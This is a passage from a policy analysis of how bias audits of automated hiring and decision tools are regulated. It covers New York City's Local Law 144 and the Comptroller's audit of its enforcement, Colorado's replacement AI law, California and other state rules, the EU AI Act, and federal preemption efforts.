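Most audits were also missing information about race or sex. In 83 per cent of them, the tool had assessed some applicants whose race or sex the auditor did not know, and in several these people outnumbered everyone else. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing answers could change a group's selection rate:

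selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

For example, a tool might select 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50 per cent of the group with the highest selection rate, a ratio of 0.90. If another 50 applicants did not give their race, and all of them were Black and rejected, the true rate for Black applicants would be 45 ÷ 150, or 30 per cent, and the ratio would be 0.60. If all 50 were Black and selected, the ratio would be 1.27.

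On these assumptions, 70 per cent of the ratios could really have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is an extreme case, because the people who gave no answer are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these people were divided between groups like everyone else, the figure fell to 28 per cent. That is still too high for an employer to treat a ratio above 0.8 as conclusive. Yet one auditor declared that tools had "passed" when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

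Comparing one year with the next was also difficult. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers erased the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The city keeps no central collection, so the only lasting record is the one researchers made. HMDA statements were just as scattered until 1980.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

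In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the system ineffective. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in those two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints process by phoning 311, the city's general helpline. Nine of their 12 calls never reached the department, a finding that DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) also reports. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Better call handling would help, but it would not produce many more complaints if candidates don't know that a tool scored them.

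The Comptroller's staff then repeated the department's check of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the staff found at least 17 potential violations, concerning matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and where the company had posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated these, so the true number could be lower.

The result is more worrying because the 32 companies had at least tried to comply. They came from lists of employers known to have published audits, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that carries out such audits and gains from stricter enforcement.) The check revealed nothing about employers that had published no audits.

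The department had already explained part of the problem. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its head at the time told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert" in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She promised an "education-first approach". The city has a technology office that could have helped, but the Comptroller found that the department had not consulted it when deciding whether companies had broken the law. The department had also ignored its own enforcement workbook.

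Sources disagree about whether the department could investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to do so, while the Comptroller concluded that it could act on its own initiative. The department needed no special power to read audits on public websites, and it did so for 32 companies. It is less clear what it could demand from an employer that had published nothing, and a new law should specify this.

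### What the city has done since

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The first point is weak, since the department had hardly looked for violations and most of the test complaints had been misdirected. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints, consult the technology office, check that employers renewed their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It would not research why so few people complained, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or commit to fully investigating the 17 possible problems.

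The department has since become much more active, though mostly on other subjects. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, to run it. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early campaigns on hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay. In one case, delivery platforms agreed to pay more than $5 million. The department collects monthly reports to catch new violations in that case, but it has no similar reports for hiring tools.

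By November the department had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's plan for AI relies heavily on enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's October article *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

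All this makes stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, but there is little sign of it so far. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* still described enforcement as quiet and said it could tighten if the department carried out the recommendations.

### Colorado drops its impact assessments

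Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that covered lending, housing, health care and other important decisions as well as jobs. It required vendors and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it required deployers to assess each high-risk system every year. Deployers could do the assessment themselves, so even this law did not require an outside audit.

Colorado's AI Act never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, and in April a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement after Elon Musk's xAI challenged the law. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. Firms must still keep records and tell people about automated tools that "materially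 influence" important decisions. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

Enforcement may begin later than the law's start date. LawFuel reports that the hold on enforcement also covers the new law. Once the state finishes writing its rules, xAI has 28 days to ask the court to block the law, and the hold lasts until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Slow rule-making would therefore delay enforcement.

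EPIC, a privacy campaign group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the replacement law removes important safety and testing requirements. Their removal is the main loss for anyone trying to find gaps in outcomes between groups. A rejected tenant may learn that software influenced the decision, but the landlord doesn't have to check whether the software rejects one group more often.

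Colorado requires more of insurers. A separate 2021 law bars them from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. Since 2023, a rule has required life insurers to document how they test for discrimination and report to the state regulator. The state extended the rule to car and health insurers in 2025.

The regulator also drafted a test for life insurance in 2023, which was still a draft two years later. An insurer would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates. If it found a statistically significant gap of five percentage points or more, it would have to look for the inputs responsible. An insurer that approved 90 per cent of white applicants and 84 per cent of Black applicants would have to investigate, but one that approved 90 and 86 per cent would not. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but Local Law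 144 sets no gap at which an employer must act.

### California and other states

California has two sets of rules that affect automated hiring, and neither requires an outside audit. The first, from the state's Civil Rights Council, took effect in October 2025. It applies existing discrimination law to automated tools and requires employers to keep the tools' data for four years. If a candidate sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias. This gives employers some reason to test, but they don't have to show anyone the results unless a dispute arises.

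The second set of rules comes from the state's privacy regulator and covers loans and housing as well as jobs. From January 2027, businesses that already use automated systems for these decisions must give people notice, an explanation on request and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out. The rules apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, so a firm can avoid them by having each result reviewed by someone who understands it and has the authority to change it. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the reviewer considered a result or simply approved it, much as they can't tell how much weight a New York employer gives a score. In July, PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) described an "increasingly complex compliance landscape" for the state's employers.

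The Washington Legal Foundation reports that Connecticut's new law, which starts in October 2027, borrows from New York's but replaces the audit with detailed notices. Illinois has gone further. Since January 2026, an employer there breaks civil rights law if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect, and it may not use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group, but someone still has to discover the discriminatory effect.

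### The EU's self-assessment

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the vendor, which it calls the provider. It classes systems for hiring, judging creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance as high-risk. It does not list tenant screening separately. The vendor of a high-risk system must manage risks, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation and build the system to log its own operation. Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months and have a competent person oversee the system.

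The vendor of a hiring or credit system normally certifies its own compliance, and no independent auditor has to examine the system first. Regulators can later demand the documentation and data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. They can order the vendor to fix or withdraw a system that breaks the rules, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

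The EU AI Act handles exemptions better than New York's law does. A vendor that believes its hiring tool isn't high-risk must write down its reasons and enter the tool in an EU database. Regulators can then see who has claimed the exemption and check the weakest claims.

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring and credit systems to as late as December 2027, because the technical standards were not ready. It also proposed dropping the registration of exempt systems. Even on the original timetable, the duties would have applied for only four months by now, which is too short to judge how well self-assessment works.

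### The laws side by side

New York is the only place in this comparison that makes deployers hire an outside auditor.

| Law | Who reports | What the firm records | Who sees it | Who checks | What follows from a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDA (1975) | Lender | Each application, with race, sex, outcome and terms | The public, apart from some fields | Regulators and anyone who analyses the data | Nothing under HMDA itself |
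| New York City, Local Law 144 (enforced from July 2023) | Employer | Yearly success rates and ratios by race and sex | The public, if it can find them | An auditor the employer hires, then the city | Nothing under this law |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 2027, enforcement on hold) | Vendor and deployer | Documents about the system and its use | People affected; the attorney general | The attorney general | No duty to look for one |
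| Colorado, insurance (from 2023) | Insurer | How it governs and tests its models | The state regulator | The insurer, then the regulator | The insurer must record how it responded |
| California, civil rights rules (from October 2025) | Nobody routinely | Data from automated tools, for four years | The parties to a dispute | The state or a court, after a complaint | A possible discrimination claim |
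| California, privacy rules (in stages from 2026) | Business | Notices and risk assessments | Consumers see notices; the regulator can see assessments | The business, then the regulator | No set response |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (originally from August 2026) | Mainly the vendor | Technical documents and logs | Regulators; the public sees a short register entry | The vendor, then regulators | A fix, withdrawal or fine if the system breaks the Act |

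Unlike HMDA, none of the AI laws gives the public a record of each decision. New York's law makes only totals public, and the others mostly limit the information to the firm and a regulator. That protects applicants' privacy, but a community group in Denver or Los Angeles will have less information than Cleveland's groups had in 1976.

### Attempts to override state laws

The federal government may prevent states from going further. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's original law for criticism, and the department later joined xAI's lawsuit against that law, according to Enterprise DNA. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. LawFuel considers it an open question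 whether Colorado's replacement law would survive a challenge.

The risk from a federal ban on state "AI laws" probably depends on how a state writes its law. A ban would most directly threaten a stand-alone audit requirement like New York's. California's employment rules and the Illinois law might be harder to remove, because they apply general civil rights law to a new kind of tool. A state could also put an audit requirement in its civil rights law by making every employer test its selection methods, whether a recruiter or software applies them. This would cost more, but candidates would also learn whether the recruiter is any fairer than the software.
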